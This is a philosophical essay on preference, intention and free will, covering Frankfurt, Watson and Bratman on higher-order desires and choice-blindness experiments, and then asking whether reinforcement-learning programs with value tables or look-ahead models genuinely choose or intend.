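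A second-order preference might also help someone revise her ranking. Suppose a smoker prefers a cigarette to nicotine gum, and gum to having neither. She then adopts a rule that ranks having neither above a cigarette, so her preferences form a cycle. She can stop preferring a cigarette to gum, which leaves gum ≻ neither ≻ cigarette, or stop preferring gum to neither, which leaves neither ≻ cigarette ≻ gum. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (2021) models this choice with preferences over the comparisons themselves. The model describes how to make room for the new rule once she has accepted it, but doesn't explain why the rule should prevail over her earlier preferences. Frankfurt's critics have pressed him on the same point.

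### One more preference

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks whether someone could be a wanton about her second-order volitions. The unwilling addict wants the drug, wants to refrain, and wants his desire to refrain to prevail. This last want is also just a desire, so Watson says that adding it to the conflict only increases "the number of contenders" and doesn't explain why the addict should side with it.

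The objection may lead to a regress. Suppose a preference is truly the agent's own only if she has a higher-order preference in its favour, which must also be truly her own. Then her preference for abstaining needs support from a second-order preference, which needs support from a third-order one, and so on. Nobody has infinitely many such preferences. If the series stops because she is tired or hasn't thought any further, her highest preference has no support, and it is unclear where it gets its authority.

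Frankfurt had anticipated the problem. He wrote that when somebody identifies himself decisively with one of his desires, this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question arises. Watson replies that simply refusing to go higher is arbitrary. And if the decisive commitment is what matters, the orders of desire aren't essential, since a person can commit herself directly to a course of action.

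In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt compared this commitment to checking a sum. Someone who has added a column of figures and checked the result can stop checking without being arbitrary if she is confident she would keep getting the same answer. But a sum has a correct total to be confident about, and it is less clear what someone who commits to a desire is confident of, other than that she won't change her mind.

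In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt relied on *satisfaction* instead. A person identifies with a desire if she has a higher-order desire in its favour and is satisfied with that higher-order desire, meaning she has no interest in changing it. Satisfaction isn't a further attitude, so it doesn't need an endorsement of its own, and the regress stops. Bratman objected that someone might lack any interest in change because she is depressed or exhausted. For example, a woman who has failed to give up smoking twenty times may no longer resist her wish to be a contented smoker, without identifying with it.

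Perhaps no level of preference always overrides the others. *Stanovich on CEV* quotes the psychologist Keith Stanovich on John, who smokes but would prefer to prefer not to. If John finds on reflection that he prefers this wish to his preference for smoking, he is more likely to join a programme for giving up. If he finds that he likes smoking more than he likes the wish, the wish may fade. Stanovich compares people in this position to sailors who repair a boat at sea by standing on some planks while they replace others, at the risk of standing on a rotten one. A. C. W. Bethel gave a similar example in 1980 of a man who wants a Porsche, wishes he didn't, and concludes that he ought to get rid of the wish because it is spoiling his fun.

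### Values and policies

Watson's own account builds on his distinction between valuing something and being motivated to get it. He describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. The player sees nothing good in doing this, not even a slight good that other considerations outweigh. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would say make up a good and defensible life if she were calm and not deceiving herself. These values, together with her beliefs about the facts, lead to judgements about what she should do, all things considered. She is a free agent to the extent that she can act on these judgements.

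Watson thinks people usually start by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires should move them. The smoker concludes that abstaining is better, and for the same reasons wants her desire to abstain to prevail. If this is right, her second-order preference is a by-product of a first-order one, at least when "preference" is used in its judged sense. The preference analysis would then already include the kind of attitude that self-government depends on, though it would not guarantee that she acts on it.

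Watson also has an answer to the regress. People can't dissociate themselves from all their values at once, because they can reject some only from the standpoint of other values. But it may be hard to tell what someone's values are. Watson admits that a strong desire can influence what seems worthwhile while the desire lasts. Someone's upbringing can also leave her averse to divorce even though she sees no justification for staying married. Being calm may help her separate her values from these influences, but she could still be repeating what her parents taught her.

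Another difficulty, which Watson himself raised in 1987, is that people sometimes wholeheartedly do what they don't judge best. A climber may think it would be more sensible to stay at home, but find a dangerous face thrilling and go up it without any feeling that she is acting against her will.

Bratman's answer, developed in a series of papers from about 2000, uses his theory of planning. He argues that people have *self-governing policies*, which are general intentions about how to treat their desires when they deliberate. A man with a bad temper may have a policy of never treating his desire for revenge as a reason to act. The smoker may have a policy of giving her craving no weight when she decides how to spend an evening. Such a policy is a higher-order attitude because it concerns a desire. Bratman thinks its authority comes from the way it connects what she did last year with what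 she plans for next year, which helps make her a single agent over time, and not from its being higher-order. She must also be satisfied with the policy, meaning that it doesn't conflict with her other self-governing policies.

This account can accommodate the climber, who may have a policy of giving great weight to adventure without judging that this is the best way to live. It also explains what the exhausted smoker lacks, which is a policy of treating her craving as a reason. But people can feel alienated from their policies too. A man may organise his life around his father's rule against idleness for thirty years and resent the rule the whole time. Bratman could say that the resentment is evidence of a conflicting policy, but it may be only a feeling.

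If Bratman is right, self-government requires more than preferences, even higher-order ones. The smoker's preference for preferring to abstain could reverse whenever she had a bad day, just as the traveller's preference for the train could reverse when a friend offered her a better car. A policy, however, is supposed to last through such changes.

### Where is the agent?

David Velleman thought that theories of ordinary action were also missing something. In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), he complained that in the usual causal account the person seems to do nothing, and is only the place where her desires, beliefs and intentions have their effects. He described the problem as "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind" (quoted in Jennifer Hornsby's *Agency and Alienation*).

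In Velleman's example, a man meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. As they talk, his remarks become sharper, until the two quarrel and end the friendship. He later realises that old grievances had turned into a resolution to break with his friend, and that this resolution had produced his harsh words. The causes are of the usual kind, with no sudden fright like the climber's. But the man might well say that it was his resentment speaking, not him.

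The preference analysis can explain part of this. The man apparently never considered ending the friendship and keeping it as options, so he doesn't meet the first condition. But Velleman could change the example so that the man does compare them and prefers to end the friendship. A preference, like a desire, is a state of a person, so we can still ask what the man himself contributed.

Velleman proposed that the desire to act in accordance with reasons plays the role we ordinarily give to the agent. If the smoker thinks her reasons for abstaining are better, this desire adds its strength to her desire to abstain, and together they may outweigh the craving. This proposal would also stop the regress. The smoker can step back from her craving and ask whether it is a good reason to smoke, but she can't step back from the desire to act in accordance with reasons in the same way, because asking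 whether there is a good reason to act on it would already express that desire.

Velleman's appeal to a desire to act on the better reasons has trouble with weakness of will. Someone who lights a cigarette against her better judgement seems to do it herself, even though that desire was outweighed. Velleman could say that the relevant desire is only to act for *some* reason, and the pleasure of smoking is a reason. But then the desire doesn't favour abstaining over smoking, so it can't add its strength to the better reasons. It is also hard to believe that a two-year-old who reaches for a biscuit has a desire about reasons. Most importantly, if a preference can't stand in for the agent because it is only a state of hers, it is unclear why a desire about reasons can.

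Hornsby rejects the causal story that creates the problem. She thinks we should recognise an agent's place in the world she inhabits and stop looking for her among the workings of her mind. A defender of the preference analysis can agree that the smoker, not her preference, lights the cigarette. Saying that she lit it because she preferred to, and that this preference guided her hand, describes how *she* did it. This reply seems right as long as the defender doesn't also promise to explain what a person is in terms of preferences alone.

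Christian List and Wlodek Rabinowicz discuss a related worry about endorsement in "Two Intuitions about Free Will" (2014). People tend to think that a free agent could have done otherwise and that she intentionally endorses what she does. These ideas seem to conflict. If the smoker's entire history leaves open whether she will light the cigarette or put it away, whichever she does may look like random picking.

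List and Rabinowicz distinguish between what a person can do and what she can do *with endorsement*. If a smoker endorses putting her cigarette away, she can still light it, but not with endorsement. If she puts it away, she had an alternative and did not merely pick between the two. They conclude that free will can require both alternatives and endorsement, but can't generally require the ability to do otherwise with endorsement.

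Their distinction fits the preference analysis well, since the analysis requires the agent to have an alternative that she considers open but doesn't prefer. The distinction also shows that endorsement need not be a second-order attitude. The smoker may endorse putting the cigarette away simply by judging it better than lighting it. A stronger urge to put it away would not be enough for endorsement, because the wanton addict also acts on his strongest urge.

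### Is reflection too much to ask?

People rarely review their motives before they act. A ten-month-old who drops one toy to pick up another hasn't asked whether she should act on her interest in the second. A pianist in the middle of a fast passage doesn't think about her motives, and might stumble if she did. A man who turns left at the same junction every morning usually does so while thinking about something else.

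Frankfurt didn't require reflection for action, and later argued that even a spider guides its own legs. He also noted that people's wills can conform to their second-order volitions without effort or forethought, as when someone who wants to be kind is naturally moved by kindness. Watson's account is more open to the objection that it demands too much, because it requires people to judge what is best. Oxford University Press' *Gary Watson*, a set of study questions, mentions the worry that children and people with Alzheimer's disease would have trouble meeting this requirement. But Watson's conditions are for free action, which he distinguishes from intentional action, so the worry is about who acts freely.

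There is also a general argument that reflection can't be necessary for acting intentionally. People often review their motives on purpose. If every intentional action had to follow a review, each of these reviews would have to follow another one. Gilbert Ryle argued similarly in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against the idea that intelligent actions must follow intelligent planning. Locke's view that people have the power to suspend a desire raises the same question about what leads them to suspend it.

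Critics can object that the preference analysis itself is too demanding, since it requires agents to consider at least two options. The man at the junction doesn't compare left with right. A defender can reply that the man compared them long ago and that his ranking still guides him, because he would notice a barrier across the road and turn back. Similarly, the pianist prefers to play the piece in a certain way and leaves the individual notes to her training. This reply is less plausible for the infant, who may have no earlier comparison to rely on. Either she compares the toys in some simple way, or she acts without the capacity that the necessity claim requires.

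Animals sometimes behave as though they had second-order preferences. In 1972, Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green offered pigeons two seconds of access to grain immediately, or four seconds of access after a four-second delay. The pigeons generally took the small, immediate reward. The experimenters then let them choose earlier, between two keys. After a wait, one key led to the same two options, and the other led only to the large, delayed reward. The pigeons chose the key that kept both options open when the wait was short, but when it was long they chose the key that removed the tempting immediate reward.

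This is rather like leaving one's cigarettes at home. But we can predict what the pigeons did without supposing that they have preferences about their preferences. Suppose that a reward is worth its size divided by one plus the delay in seconds. With no wait:

- small reward: 2/1 = 2
- large reward: 4/5 = 0.8

With an extra wait of ten seconds:

- small reward: 2/11 ≈ 0.18
- large reward: 4/15 ≈ 0.27

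The ranking reverses because both rewards are further away. A pigeon that then prefers the large reward has a first-order reason to peck the key that guarantees it. The same could be true of some people who lock up their cigarettes, so such behaviour is weak evidence of second-order preferences in any creature.

Self-government in Frankfurt's or Bratman's sense seems to require reflection, since a creature that never considers its motives can't deliberately change them. It is less clear that moral responsibility requires it. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes he ought to turn Jim in, and he blames himself for helping. Nomy Arpaly and others think Huck deserves credit because he responds to Jim as a fellow human being, whatever he thinks of his own motives. If they are right, someone can deserve credit for acting on a motive she rejects.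 Responsibility may also develop gradually. In "Freedom and Resentment", Strawson says parents have to treat young children partly as people they can resent or thank and partly as creatures to manage, and the balance shifts constantly as the children grow up.

### Swapped photographs

Anyone who wants to govern her motives needs to know roughly what they are. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested a small part of this self-knowledge in an experiment published in 2005. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons for the choice. Three times in each session, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

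People noticed the switch at the time in about 13 per cent of these trials. Including everyone who said afterwards that they had suspected something raised the figure to no more than about 26 per cent. The others gave reasons for choosing a face they hadn't chosen. One man said that he liked earrings, though the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any. The researchers found that these explanations were about as emotional, specific and certain as explanations of real choices. They called the effect *choice blindness*.

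The effect also occurs with tastes, smells and moral opinions, not only with faces. In 2010, Hall and colleagues asked 180 shoppers to taste pairs of jams and smell pairs of teas, choose one of each pair, and then try it again. The jars had a compartment at each end, so the experimenters could secretly turn them over. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In a 2012 survey of moral opinions, the researchers reversed two of each person's answers, and 69 per cent of the 160 people missed at least one reversal. Many of them then argued for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

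Someone who explains why she preferred a face she had rejected can't be reporting the preference that guided her choice. Since her explanation resembles the ones people give for their real choices, some of those could be invented too. But the experiments don't rule out that a preference guided the original choice. The man who liked earrings may have pointed to the other woman because he preferred her face, and then trusted the photograph in his hand more than his memory. Some people may have had only weak preferences, although participants were no better at noticing the switch when the two faces were less alike.

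When Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces in 2013, an interviewer helped some participants recall how they had chosen. These participants detected about 80 per cent of the switches, compared with about a third without this help. This suggests that people can often find out more about their choices than they spontaneously report.

The preference analysis requires that people act because of a preference, but not that they can later say which one. Choice blindness is more of a problem for theories on which people govern themselves by endorsing the motives they act on. If someone is wrong about her motive, she may endorse one that did not influence what she did.

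### Choosing first and preferring later

A preference that someone wrongly reports can later become real. In a 2014 study, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between the same faces a second time. When the faces had been switched after the first choice, people often chose the one they had originally rejected but believed they had chosen. A preference formed after the switch may have guided the second choice but can't have guided the first.

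Psychologists had long thought that choosing something makes people like it more. In a 1956 experiment, Jack Brehm asked women to rate household goods, let each choose one of two items to keep, and asked them to rate the goods again. On average, they rated the item they chose higher than before and the one they rejected lower. The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their attitudes don't fit what they have done.

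Keith Chen and Jane Risen argued in 2010 that the design had a statistical flaw, which many later experiments shared. Ratings are imprecise, and a person's choice is further evidence of what she liked all along. Suppose a woman's true ratings of two posters are 6 and 4, but each rating she gives is equally likely to be one point too high or too low. She happens to rate both at 5 the first time, then chooses the one she likes more. Her next ratings will be 6 and 4 on average, so the gap grows from 0 to 2 even though her preferences haven't changed.

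Chen and Risen tested this by changing the order of the steps. Some people ranked a set of pictures, chose between two of them, and ranked the set again. Others ranked the set twice before choosing. The second group's choice couldn't have affected either ranking, but the picture they later chose still tended to rise between the rankings relative to the one they later rejected. So at least part of the change in the older experiments could have occurred even if choosing had no effect.

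Later experiments have found an effect that this flaw can't explain. Tali Sharot and colleagues (2010) told people that they were choosing between holiday destinations that appeared on the screen too briefly to see. The screen actually showed nonsense, so existing preferences couldn't influence the choice. Afterwards, people gave slightly higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had chosen, but not to the ones they thought a computer had chosen for them. Enisman and colleagues (2021) combined 43 studies that avoid the flaw, with about 2,200 participants, in a meta-analysis and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

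So when the woman who became a clarinettist says years later that she always preferred music to the law, she may be reporting a preference that her choice helped to produce. If she had no preference between the careers when she chose, the later preference can't have been the intention with which she began, though it may be part of why she still plays.

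## When a machine that ranks its options counts as choosing

We can look up how some computer programs rank their options, but not how the clarinettist ranked her two careers on the day she chose. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and keeps an estimate, called a *value*, of how much reward each action brings. Suppose such a program has two actions, A with a value of 1.0 and B with a value of 0.8. After each action, it moves that action's value a tenth of the way towards the reward it received.

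What the program does also depends on a rule for selecting actions. One common rule takes the action with the highest value, so the program always does A. Under another rule, *softmax*, it does A with probability

*P*(A) = *e*^(1.0/*T*) / (*e*^(1.0/*T*) + *e*^(0.8/*T*)),

where *T*, the temperature, sets how random the selection is. If *T* is 0.2, the formula gives *e*⁵/(*e*⁵ + *e*⁴), which is about 0.73. The program then does A about 73 per cent of the time and B the other 27 per cent. Designers use rules like this because a program that never tried B could not pick up that B had become the better action.

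### Does it prefer A?

The program's ranking consists of two numbers that exist before it acts, so anyone can read them and predict what it will do. If someone swaps them, a program that takes the maximum switches to B. A coin sorter's "preferences", by contrast, only describe its behaviour, in that small coins go down one chute. So the program seems to meet the third and fourth conditions of the preference analysis, since it ranks A first and does A because of the ranking.

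A value is, on its face, a prediction of reward, and predicting that A will bring more reward is not yet preferring A. The prediction becomes a preference when the selection rule makes the program reliably take the action with the highest value. This is close to Lumer's account of an intention as a belief that an action is the best of those under consideration. It is a very minimal version, since the program's only measure of better or worse is the size of a number.

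The first two conditions are harder to meet. The program has an entry for each action, but the entry for A describes it only as the first output. The program also has no record of which actions it can perform. Suppose someone cuts the wire for A, so that selecting it brings no reward. The program keeps selecting A until its value has fallen from 1.0 to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729, which is finally lower than B's. The lower value reflects the missing reward, but the program still has no record that it can't do A. A person who found that her arm was paralysed would stop intending to raise it even if she still wanted to.

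Under softmax, the program sometimes does B. It draws a number between 0 and 1, and does A if the number is below 0.73. Suppose it draws 0.9 and does B. If B's value had been 0.4, the probability of A would have been about 0.95, and the same draw would have produced A. So B's value is part of the reason the program did B, but the program's ranking of A and B is not. On the preference analysis, it did not do B intentionally. Doing B isn't picking either, because the two values aren't tied, and it isn't weakness of will, because the program has no stronger motive for B that overcomes its judgement.

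By the program's own values, the mixture yields about 0.95 per turn on average, while always doing A yields 1.0. This counts against the possible defense that the program prefers the mixture. Mixing makes sense only to someone who suspects that the values are wrong or out of date. The designer may well have suspected this when choosing the temperature, but the program does not.

### List's three conditions

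List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets out a test for whether a machine chooses. He holds that an artificial system has free will, in a practically useful sense, if and only if it has:

- *intentional agency*: it can act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires;
- *alternative possibilities*: there are different courses of action it could take;
- *causal control*: those states are the difference-making causes of what it does.

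He counts a ranking, or an assignment of utilities, as a kind of desire. He also argues that the second condition comes with the first. Explaining a vote by the voter's preferences assumes that she had several parties to choose from, considered them in light of her goals, and chose one for that reason. Such explanations answer the question "why this rather than that?" We can explain why the program did A rather than B by pointing to the values 1.0 and 0.8, but we can explain why it did B rather than A just now only by pointing to the draw.

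For causal control, List uses a test that he developed with Peter Menzies. A mental state is a difference-making cause of an action if two counterfactuals are true:

1. Without that state, the person would not perform the action.
2. With that state, in other similar circumstances, she would also perform it.

His example is voting "yes" in a committee by raising his arm. If he didn't intend to vote yes, his arm would stay down, and if he intended it in slightly different circumstances, his arm would still go up. A particular pattern of firing neurons is too specific to satisfy the first counterfactual, because without exactly that pattern, a slightly different one would still have raised his arm.

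If the state is *valuing A above B*, both counterfactuals are true of the program's doing A under the rule that takes the maximum. Under softmax, neither is strictly true, because the program would still do A 27 per cent of the time with the values swapped, and it often does B with the values as they are. But it would be too strict to conclude that the ranking has no control, since people sometimes intend to raise an arm but get distracted and don't. List also describes control in terms of variables that produce systematic changes in what we want to explain. Swapping the values changes the frequency of A from 73 to 27 per cent, which is systematic enough. In that sense, the ranking controls how often the program does A, but not what it does on a particular turn.

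List argues that a computer running a deterministic algorithm can still have alternatives, because what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. Only one thing can happen next given the exact state of every logic gate. But many different states of the gates fit the same description of the system's goals and representations, so several things may be possible at that level.

The softmax program illustrates this. Computers usually produce their "random" numbers by a deterministic procedure, so the full state of the machine fixes whether it will do A or B, but its values and temperature leave both open. The program that takes the maximum raises a difficulty for List, because its values and rule already fix that it will do A, even at the higher level. If openness at that level is what matters, only the program with the random draw has alternatives, although the draw gives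 it no more control.

List would probably not accept this result. He says that his friends can predict he will order a non-alcoholic drink, and that he could still order something else. He must therefore mean that the other drinks are available to someone with his abilities, whatever his preferences. That is a reasonable sense of "could", and it is close to the sense that helps with the willing addict, who would refrain if he preferred to. In this sense B is open to both programs, and the account of levels explains less.

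### When the explanation is only evidence

To find out whether a system meets these conditions, List uses a method from Daniel Dennett, who called explaining something by its beliefs and desires taking the *intentional stance* towards it. Dennett held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is by definition an intentional system. List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer. For him, our need for such explanations is evidence that a system is an agent but doesn't make it one, just as the success of theories of gravity is evidence that gravity exists but doesn't create it.

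List uses this evidence to exclude simple machines. A chess computer appears to consider its moves and choose the one that scores highest on its objective function, but we can also describe it, without mentioning choice, as a device that goes from each board position to exactly one next position. A thermostat is simpler still. List would attribute free will only where treating a system as choosing is clearly the better explanation. He adds in a footnote that if stating the rule for the next position requires the objective function, the description may not have eliminated choice.

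The program with two actions easily fails this test because, under the rule that takes the maximum, "it always does A" fully describes its behaviour as long as nothing changes. Adding more actions doesn't help by itself. A program with 1,000 situations and ten actions in each stores 10,000 values, whereas a list of what it does in each situation has only 1,000 entries. The values become useful when the rewards change because, unlike the list, they help explain how the program's behaviour will shift.

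A deeper problem is that the need for an explanation depends on who is explaining. List says that when a system is so complex that non-intentional explanations are practically infeasible, we may treat it as we treat people. But a better-equipped observer might not need intentional explanations. Since List treats the need only as evidence, he can say that the system is an agent whether or not this observer needs to call it one. He must then explain what the need is evidence of. On the preference analysis, it is evidence that a ranking of the system's own actions guides what it does. Where we can inspect the ranking directly, as in the program, we don't need the indirect evidence.

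List discusses two other philosophers who reach conclusions like his. John Maier argued in 2023 that AI systems can have free will because we can view them as agents that make choices and can model them with decision theory. Frank Martela went further in 2025, arguing that agents built on large language models already have what he calls *functional* free will, as opposed to physical free will. List agrees with the general approach but dislikes the distinction, since it suggests that functional free will is a lesser kind. He also leaves open whether any current system qualifies. The two-action program would qualify most easily under Maier's argument, because decision theory applies to a choice between 1.0 and 0.8. That seems a reason to require more than that the theory applies.

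Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, accept a version of what List wants to avoid. They argue, from the viewpoint of reinforcement learning, that any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to a reference frame. The present case shows why. If we draw the system's boundary round the values, the selection rule and the source of random numbers, then doing B comes from inside the system. If we leave the source of random numbers outside, an external disturbance made the system do B.

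Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that if agency depends on where we draw a system's boundary, it is a property of perspective and not an objective feature of the system. This doesn't follow, because a train's speed is relative to a frame but is still a matter of fact once we have chosen the frame. The more serious question is whether anything makes one boundary the right one. We have no settled practice for programs like the fairly settled one we have for people, which counts a twitch as coming from the body but not from the agent.

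### Intention as a calculation

Computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to apply it to machines. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, represent an agent by the probabilities and utilities it assigns to what might happen. On their definition, an agent intended an action *a* if:

1. it did *a*;
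2. *a* was not the only action possible;
3. the expected utility of *a* was at least as high as that of every alternative.

If we treat the program's values as expected utilities, the program intends A whenever it does A, and never intends B. The definition used here is the preference analysis with two changes. Its third condition allows ties, so the hungry man with two equal dates intends whichever he takes. It also applies only to what he actually did, so he doesn't intend both.

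The definition also drops the causal condition. The climber who loosens his grip from fright does what he ranks highest, so he would seem to have intended it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that by the time he let go, he had no alternative, so the second condition fails. This gives the right answer, but only because whoever builds the model has already decided that the climber had lost control of his hand, which can't be determined from the definition.

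They define intending an *outcome* separately. Roughly, someone who does *a* intends to affect a set of things if some other action would be at least as good were those things guaranteed to turn out as they would under *a*, and if no smaller set meets that condition. In one of their examples, a man can take either of two jobs. Each pays $1,000, which he values at 5, and he values working at -1. The first job would also impress his girlfriend, which he values at 3, and the second would please his parents, which he values at 2. He takes the first job because it is worth 7 to him, while the second is worth 6 and no job is worth 0.

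His intention in taking the job depends on which alternative we compare it with. Compared with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. Having only one of these without working would be worth 5 or 3, but having both would be worth 8, which is more than the 7 he gets from the job. Compared with the second job, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, because if she were impressed in any case, the second job would be worth 9. His ranking is the same in both comparisons, so it doesn't determine his intention until someone specifies what he was choosing the job over. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the modeller chooses the comparison, guided by what is normal or expected.

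Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this definition. In their simplest version, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if guaranteeing that *another* action also caused the outcome would make that other action just as good. Their full version compares whole policies, which are rules for acting in each situation. Let *π* be the agent's policy and *π̂* another it could have followed. The agent intentionally causes certain outcomes with *π* if

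*EU*(*π*) ≤ *EU*(*π̂*, with those outcomes fixed as *π* would make them),

where *EU* is expected utility and the set of outcomes is as small as possible. A wider set can include the outcomes in question when no single one was reason enough to act.

In one of their cases, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. Suppose the money is worth 10 to him, the garage 4, and he minds about the car by 1, so that the fire is worth 5. The same calculation works for the two bombers, with the earlier numbers of 100 for weakening the enemy and −30 for the children's deaths:

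| Agent and outcome | Value of acting | Value of not acting if the outcome came about anyway | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob: getting the money | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| Bob: the loss of Alice's car | 5 | −1 | No |
| Terror Bomber: the deaths | 70 | 70 | Yes |
| Strategic Bomber: the deaths | 70 | −30 | No |

Terror Bomber and Strategic Bomber have the same preference between bombing and not bombing, which had caused trouble for the preference analysis. But their preferences differ on the supposition that the children will die anyway. Terror Bomber would then have nothing to gain from bombing, while Strategic Bomber would still need to destroy the munitions plant. A defender of the analysis can therefore explain what each man aims at by his preferences between actions, as long as these include preferences under suppositions.

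Ward and colleagues also correct a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier account, which says that an agent who intends to affect something intends the best result it thinks possible. Take a program that recommends videos and gets reward while its user watches. Its best result might be that the user falls asleep with the app running, which the program can't bring about. Under the older definition, the program intends that result but not the ordinary watching that its recommendations cause. Ward and colleagues prove that under their own definition, an agent intends only outcomes that its decision causes, according to its own model of the world.

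For an action someone has performed, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition reduces intention to preference, apart from the judgement about control that goes into the model. Ward and colleagues reduce the intention *with which* someone acts to preferences plus beliefs about causes. They explicitly distinguish this from acting intentionally and from intending to do something in the future. We can't tell from either account when the woman with the job offer comes to intend to take the job next spring.

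### Removing the reason to act

Since it is hard to examine what a trained system believes, Ward and colleagues add a test that uses behaviour alone. An observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the system changes its policy. If it does, it intended the outcome. They apply this test to programs trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to a coin at the end of each level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of one program, it ran past the coin to the end as usual, so it was not aiming for the coin. Another program, which had trained with coins in various places, stopped running to the end when the coin was right in front of it, and so passed the test.

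Suppose both of the two-action program's actions now bring a reward of 1.0. Under the rule that takes the maximum, the program never tries B, so B's value stays at 0.8 and the program keeps doing A for ever. By the behavioural test, the reward wasn't its reason for doing A. Under softmax, the program keeps trying B, B's value rises from 0.8 through 0.82 and 0.838 towards 1.0, and A's share falls from 73 to 50 per cent. The random draw undermines the program's individual choices, but it also lets the program respond when its reason for favouring A disappears.

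Ward and colleagues show that the behavioural test agrees with their main definition if the system always adapts optimally and changes its policy only for a strict gain. Neither version of the program meets both conditions. Ward and colleagues also admit that the test may ascribe intentions to a very broad range of systems, and that it works only if the observer's causal model matches the system's own.

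Kagan and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can't show whether a system is an agent, since very different mechanisms can produce similar behaviour. They think agency requires a system's way of processing inputs to change as a result of its own activity. This rules out reflexes, which only map inputs to outputs, and systems that have a memory but process inputs in a fixed way. Our program seems to fail this requirement if its values are frozen, and to meet it while it learns.

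But the difference depends on how we describe the program. We can say that learning changes its rule for turning situations into actions, or equally that the rule is always "apply softmax, then move the value a tenth of the way towards the reward" and the values are just memory. Any program with a fixed learning procedure allows both descriptions. Kagan and colleagues would need a reason to prefer the first, and they could hardly appeal to an observer's convenience, having criticised others for doing so.

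### Somebody else's purpose

Some critics think none of this matters because machines lack minds. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, note that philosophers usually explain intentional action by mental states, and that AI systems "are not known to have mental states as historically discussed". They take this to suggest that such systems lack the fundamental characteristics of genuine agency. But not knowing whether AI systems have mental states is at most a reason to suspend judgement about their agency.

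Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, claim to have built programs with the missing states. Their programs, based on a theory from neurobiology, contain probabilities for how the world is and separate probabilities for which observations the program is to favour. They call these beliefs and preferences, and argue that actions resulting from the two meet Davidson's requirements. The separation is an advantage over a single table of values, which combines what will happen with what is worth having. But labelling a number "preference" doesn't make it one. Wilson and colleagues also say that such a program always selects its actions correctly given its beliefs and preferences, so any apparent irrationality must come from the beliefs or preferences themselves. The program could therefore never show weakness of will, which Davidson took care to allow for.

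Charles Taylor made a deeper objection in 1985, which Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, applies to current AI. A machine may be calculating a payroll, but only because people use it for that. If somebody used the same program to work out the digits of pi, it would be calculating pi. Taylor calls this a *derivative* purpose, and says that people and animals have *original* purposes. Dai argues that greater capability doesn't give a machine original purposes, since even a system that checks its own outputs against written principles got those principles from people.

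Taylor's objection combines two points, one about where a purpose comes from and one about what determines it now. The point about origins would also rule out many human choices, since people get many of their desires from evolution and their parents. A woman who likes music because her mother brought her up to like it is still choosing when she puts on a record. O'Brien asks for only some independence from the desires that biology or a designer supplied. The learning program has a little of this, because its designer may not have known whether A or B would rank higher, but it has no independence from the reward.

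The payroll machine's purpose changes with its user, whereas our program ranks A first whatever anyone wants from it. A better objection is that what A does depends on what it is connected to. If someone connects the first output to a heating valve instead of an advertisement, the same number then puts opening a valve first. The program can't be said to prefer opening the valve, because nothing in it concerns valves. The first condition raised the same problem, since the program ranks outputs that happen to be actions of one kind or another without representing them as such.

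### A program that looks ahead

Some reinforcement learning programs have a model that predicts what each action will lead to, and they search through these predictions before they act. In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*, Patrick Butlin argues that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those that search ahead with a model can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

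A simple maze, which Wilson and colleagues use to test their own programs, shows what looking ahead adds. One arm has cheese, the other has an electric shock, and a cue elsewhere in the maze shows which is which. Suppose cheese is worth 1, a shock is worth −1, and each arm is equally likely to have the cheese. Entering an arm at once is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. If the cue is reliable, going to it first and then to the arm with the cheese is worth 1. A program that works this out goes to the cue because it ranks that option highest, and it goes in order to find out where the cheese is. The softmax program may also gain information when it does B, but nothing in it favoured gaining that information.

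A look-ahead program also deals better with the cut wire. If its model includes the fact that the first output no longer does anything, it drops A without three wasted tries. Its preference also has some content of its own, because it favours an action as leading to the cue and then to the cheese. Reconnecting its outputs would make its predictions false, whereas a bare table of values makes no predictions about what the outputs do. These programs therefore have a much better claim to meet the first two conditions.

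Taylor would still deny that they have purposes, because "things matter" to agents. Adding 100 to each of the values in the first program illustrates his point. They become 101.0 and 100.8, and under either rule the program behaves exactly as before. Subtracting 100 makes no difference either. A person might rank two holidays by the same margin as two tortures, but it would matter enormously to them which pair they had to choose from, and nothing in the program corresponds to that.

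This seems a good reason to doubt that the program can be well or badly off. It is a weaker reason to deny that the program chooses, because the person's ranking, not her terror, also settles which torture she picks. List similarly holds that a system could have free will without experiencing anything. Someone who thinks preferring requires feeling will disagree, but will then have to say that people never choose between options they feel nothing about.

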